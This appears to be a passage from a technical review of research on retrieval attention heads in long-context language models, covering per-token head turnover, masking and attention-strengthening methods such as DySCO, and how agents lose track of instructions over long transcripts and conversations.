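About a third of the average gain also appears in the control, so that part does not depend on retrieval heads. Summaries improved most in absolute terms, but they improved slightly more in the control than with the method. Re-ranking and citation account for over four fifths of the method's advantage over the control. Recall of planted items hardly changed, since it was already near its maximum. General abilities stayed roughly the same, with small losses in maths and programming and a gain on science questions.

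The other models improved less. Qwen3-8B rose from 44.7 to 45.6 at 128,000 tokens, and the control reached 45.5. A second control, which switched off heads entirely at random, appears slightly ahead at 45.9 in the main results, but this lead is doubtful because its scores on the individual tasks average only 44.9. Ma and Okazaki also reported gains of about half a point at 64,000 tokens for Olmo-3, after correcting an error in their experiments on that model. They suggest that the method works best when a few heads do most of the retrieval, because switching those heads off then damages the answers more, but this pattern is tentative because they tested only four models.

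Training on short conversations improved Llama's performance at 128,000 tokens, even though the instructions averaged 64 tokens and Llama's answers 495. The average retrieval score of the 40 targeted heads also rose by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. These two results together would be surprising if long inputs relied on a different set of heads from short ones. The evidence is only indirect, because Ma and Okazaki trained all the model's weights and measured the retrieval scores on needle tests of up to 5,000 tokens.

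## Retrieval during long answers and agent transcripts

Most of the experiments so far asked a model a single question and graded a short answer. In ordinary use, a model may write thousands of tokens, each of which can depend on a different part of the input. Models lost written reasoning when Wu and colleagues masked their retrieval heads, which suggests that retrieval continues throughout a long answer. An agent is a model that calls tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and acts on the results over many steps. Its input is a transcript that grows with every instruction, action and tool result.

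### A different set of heads for each token

The original retrieval score is an average over whole answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored heads at every token instead. They counted a head as active at a token if it met Wu and colleagues' criterion for copying that token. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier. They compared the active heads with fixed lists of the heads that scored highest on average, measuring overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set:

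| Model | Active heads per token | Active at least once | Overlap with top 20 | Overlap with top 100 | Highest possible overlap with top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
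| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The active heads changed quickly from one token to the next, with an overlap of only 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 0.51 in the other models.

The low overlap with the top 20 understates how well the fixed list does, because sets of different sizes cannot overlap fully. If all 13 active heads in Llama-3.1-8B were in the top 20, the overlap would be 0.65. The reported 0.35 corresponds to roughly eight or nine of the 13.

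The active heads rotate mostly within a fixed pool of 100, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a tenth of all heads. Most of the 238 heads active at some point must therefore be active only rarely. The last column of the table, calculated from Lin and colleagues' averages, gives the overlap if the top 100 contained every active head. The measured values are so close to it that about nine tenths or more of the active heads must come from the top 100 in every model. Lin and colleagues also argue that the active heads do not simply rotate within a larger fixed pool, because the overlap falls further when they extend the list to 100 heads. But the overlap would fall even if they did, since most of a longer list is idle at any one token.

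Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, found less turnover with a graded measure. They scored each head by how strongly it attended to a single position, ignoring the attention sink and recent text, and ranked the heads by their total scores over the whole answer. This overall ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with the ranking at the last token of the prompt and 0.77 with the ranking at the first token of the answer. When models wrote code, the correlation at the first token was only 0.41 because answers usually open with formatting, but it was again 0.77 at the first token with real content. Go and Park conclude that the active heads change mainly when the model switches from reading the prompt to writing the answer, and at formatting tokens.

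The two studies are compatible because, under the all-or-nothing criterion, a head stops qualifying as soon as another token gets slightly more of its attention, while its graded score hardly changes. The shift between reading and writing also fits the two stages of retrieval that Oskin separated in Mistral. But Go and Park found that heads outside the usual retrieval lists also matter on tasks other than recall, which include writing tool calls and code, as agents do.

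### Masking and predicting the momentary heads

In needle tests, Lin and colleagues also masked the heads active at each token. They ran Llama-3.1-8B once to identify those heads, then masked them and ran the model again to produce the token. Retrieval failed at almost every context length and needle depth. Masking the same average number of heads, chosen at random or from the top of the fixed list, did much less damage, and they call the heads active at each token irreplaceable.

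This comparison is nearly circular. The active heads are defined as those attending to the right token at that moment, so masking them removes every head known to be copying it. Masking 13 heads from the fixed list leaves at least four or five active heads unmasked at a typical token, so it would do less damage even if all these heads were interchangeable. A fairer test would choose the momentary heads without using the token they copy, for instance from the same point in a run with a different identifier, and would mask equal numbers of active heads in both conditions.

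In a more informative experiment, Lin and colleagues masked increasing numbers of active heads on 5,000-token inputs. Other heads then became active, including up to seven from the fixed top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 heads were masked. Backup heads evidently exist here too, but unlike the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit, they cannot make up for the loss.

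They also report that the model's hidden states predict which heads will be active. The strongest correlation between the final hidden state and the heads' scores was 0.966 at the same token, 0.931 one token later and 0.915 two tokens later. Only the two later figures measure prediction, since the final hidden state already contains what the heads wrote at the same token. Those two may be high simply because a model in the middle of reciting an identifier will probably still be reciting it two tokens later.

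*On-Demand Attention* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence of prediction. At each token, the model first ran with attention limited to the first four tokens and the latest 2,048. A small trained network then used the resulting states to decide whether to repeat the step with full attention. On RULER tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 90.7 with this system, 91.5 with full attention throughout and 32.9 with local attention only. The system used full attention for 52 percent of tokens. In Qwen3-1.7B at 16,000 tokens, choosing the same share of tokens at random lowered the score by 56 points. Before the model reads distant text, its states therefore contain information about whether that text will help, though not about which heads will read it.

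The practical value of choosing new heads at each token is uncertain. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select the parts of a document that a model could see while answering multi-fact questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave exact answers to 45.6 percent of questions when the heads were chosen at each step, and 39.8 percent when they were fixed. With ten heads, the scores were 28.6 and 28.0 percent, and random heads also scored 28.0. In Llama-3.2-3B, fixed heads did better, with 42.8 percent against 38.4.

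### Strengthening attention during the answer

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task that requires a new lookup at every step. The input lists the edges of a graph, and the model must follow them from a start node to a target. Each node on the path has only one outgoing edge, so at each step the model only has to find where the current node leads. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 percent on short inputs to about 20 percent at 32,000 tokens.

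At most steps, the model's QRHeads (retrieval heads chosen by Zhang and colleagues' score) still ranked the correct edge among the top 5 percent. But their attention to it fell sharply, as in version (c), where the same heads become unreliable. The ranking criterion is also lenient, since in an input of 1,000 edges, the correct edge can rank as low as 50th and still be in the top 5 percent.

Their method, DySCO, uses this ranking to strengthen attention while the model writes. Before each token, it runs part of the model to get the QRHeads' attention, which it averages with their attention from earlier steps. It selects the smallest set of tokens that accounts for at least 95 percent of this average, up to several thousand tokens. It then runs the whole model, adding a constant, $\log \beta$, to the selected tokens' attention scores in every head, where $\beta$ is between 2 and 3. If a head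 gives the selected tokens 0.10 of its attention and $\beta$ is 2.5, their share rises to $0.25/(0.25 + 0.90)$, or 0.22.

Ye and colleagues compared DySCO with two weaker versions on Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Graph task, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 | Multiple-choice questions, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| Random heads select the tokens | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
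| Tokens selected once, before the answer | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

On the graph task, nearly all of the gain depends on using retrieval heads, and most of it depends on updating the selection at every step. On LongBench v2, a set of reasoning tasks about realistic documents, using random heads instead gives almost half the gain, so part of the benefit there is not specific to retrieval heads.

At 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 6.7 points on LongBench v2 and 3.5 points on CLIPPER's claims about whole books. It also raised the MRCR score by 3.5 points, but the method's settings were tuned on that benchmark. On the graph task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B improved only from 1 to 2 percent, while the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 21 to 33 percent.

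The method needs no training, but it slows generation by a factor of about 1.7, from 6.1 to 3.6 tokens per second with an input of 100,000 tokens. Total computation rises by only about 2.5 percent for an answer of 4,000 tokens, because most of the computation goes into reading the input. The increase would be larger for an agent that writes a lot.

### What is different about a transcript

Much of a transcript is the model's own writing. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that attend to particular sentences in it, using 20 solutions to maths problems, averaging 4,208 tokens, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Some heads, which they called receiver heads, concentrated their attention on a few earlier sentences, mostly those where the model planned, expressed doubt or checked its work. Heads that did this strongly on one half of the problems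 tended to do so on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). Ablating receiver heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads.

This is evidence that specialised heads also attend to the model's own text, but it is unclear whether they overlap with retrieval heads. The sentences that receiver heads attended to had only slightly more effect on later sentences than others (correlation 0.22).

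Transcripts also contain many near-duplicates, such as repeated tool calls and successive versions of one file. *DeLoop* (2026) describes an agent that had to count groups of online servers. It ran the same search three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it never marked the server it had found as visited. Such a loop could occur because the model fails to find the earlier search in the transcript, or because an induction head finds it and predicts the same action again. The behaviour alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

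An agent often has to find an instruction or a state rather than a fact. An instruction such as "Never edit the test files" may share no words with the step where it applies, and the retrieval heads detected by *HeadMem* miss evidence that shares no token with the question. A state changes over time, so the agent needs its latest value. If the agent works out changes only when it needs the result, like the model in Oh and Demberg's box-swapping task, it would have to find the original statement and every later change.

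*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) points out that the software around an agent selects which parts of its history to pass to the model. A head cannot retrieve an instruction or tool result that this software has cut, so when an agent fails to use one, the cause is not necessarily a failure of attention.

### Behaviour over many turns

Tests of whether models keep following early instructions give mixed results. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found that models followed even a single instruction less reliably as a conversation grew, with drops of more than 11 percent. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 user turns, and no consistent decline as more turns passed since an instruction. Ten turns may be short by the standards of retrieval research, though. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on yes-or-no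 questions within conversations and found that the effect of length depended on the model.

A model that has stopped following an instruction can often be made to follow it again. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns, as conflicting style requests accumulated, and complied again after a reminder on the fourth. The reminder both repeated the instruction and placed it closer to the response, so the recovery does not show whether distance or the conflicting requests caused the lapse.

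Padding reduces agents' success at tasks too. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports a severe drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding, even in models with context windows of 1 million tokens or more. In the two models tested with both arrangements, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task description than when it came after.

The best-controlled of these experiments concerns failed actions. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, had Qwen3-8B carry out simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 40.1 percent of runs without errors and 6.7 percent of those in which failed actions and error messages made up at least 40 percent of the transcript. Hard tasks cause more errors, so this difference alone proves little. They therefore paused runs partway and inserted extra turns, leaving the state of the environment and the number of remaining actions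 unchanged. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for insertions a quarter and half of the way through:

| Turns inserted | Failed actions, quarter | Neutral turns, quarter | Failed actions, half | Neutral turns, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

The neutral turns contained as many tokens as the failed ones, so the content of the failures accounts for a loss of 1.9 to 3.8 points. With three inserted turns, about two thirds of the damage also occurs with neutral text. Three turns add little to an input by the standards of needle tests, so dilution across thousands of tokens is an unlikely explanation. Wang, An and colleagues state that their evidence does not identify the attention-level mechanism.

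### Attention inside conversations

Several studies explain forgotten instructions by a loss of attention, but few test this explanation. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation and proposed fading attention as a contributing cause. *Rhea* (2025) attributes the decline to a mix of early errors, dilution and a shift towards recent text.

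*Style Amnesia* (2025) found that when a speech model was told to speak slowly, the share of its attention on that instruction fell from 8.55 percent on the first turn to 0.59 percent on the fourth, while compliance also declined. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) found that attention to any one past turn shrinks as a dialogue grows, and had the model write out the relevant turn again before answering. Both studies averaged attention over many heads. That average could fall because most heads attend to recent text, even if a few retrieval heads keep attending to the instruction.

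Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran small models on two different prompts followed by the same text and measured the difference between the resulting hidden states. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference falls to a quarter when the text is ten times as long. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, mildly strengthening attention to the prompt lowered $\alpha$ in the last layer from 0.65 to 0.48. Strengthening attention to the text just after the prompt lowered it only to 0.63.

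Xiang also told a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French and then wrote to it in English for eight turns. The model stayed in French throughout 25 of 32 conversations, and throughout 29 when Xiang strengthened its attention to the instruction. Xiang treats this as only a trend, because with so few conversations the difference could be due to chance. The experiment altered every head at once, so it does not show which heads matter.

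Two of Xiang's other results complicate the fading-attention explanation. In trained models, the amount of attention on the prompt was a poor guide to the prompt's influence, because much of that attention went to attention sinks inside the prompt. An instruction's effect can also persist without the model attending to the instruction again. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could usually still identify the prompt's language from a short stretch of generated text alone, but not the prompt's details or genre. A model that has answered in French can continue from its own French replies, and presumably a lapse into English can persist in the same way.

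Most of the evidence about agents' internals concerns hidden states rather than attention heads. *REVEAL* (2026) cites work that predicts an agent's failure from its internal states, and work that steers its behaviour by altering them. *ACC* (2026) trained a model on agent transcripts and measured how individual heads' attention to distant text changed, but on MRCR and a graph task rather than on agent transcripts.

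None of these studies ablates or patches individual retrieval heads inside an agent transcript. The paired runs in *The Cost of Failure* would suit such an experiment because the right next action is the same with and without the inserted turns. A researcher could measure the retrieval heads' attention to the task description in each version, restore the attention lost to the inserted turns, and check whether the success rate recovers.
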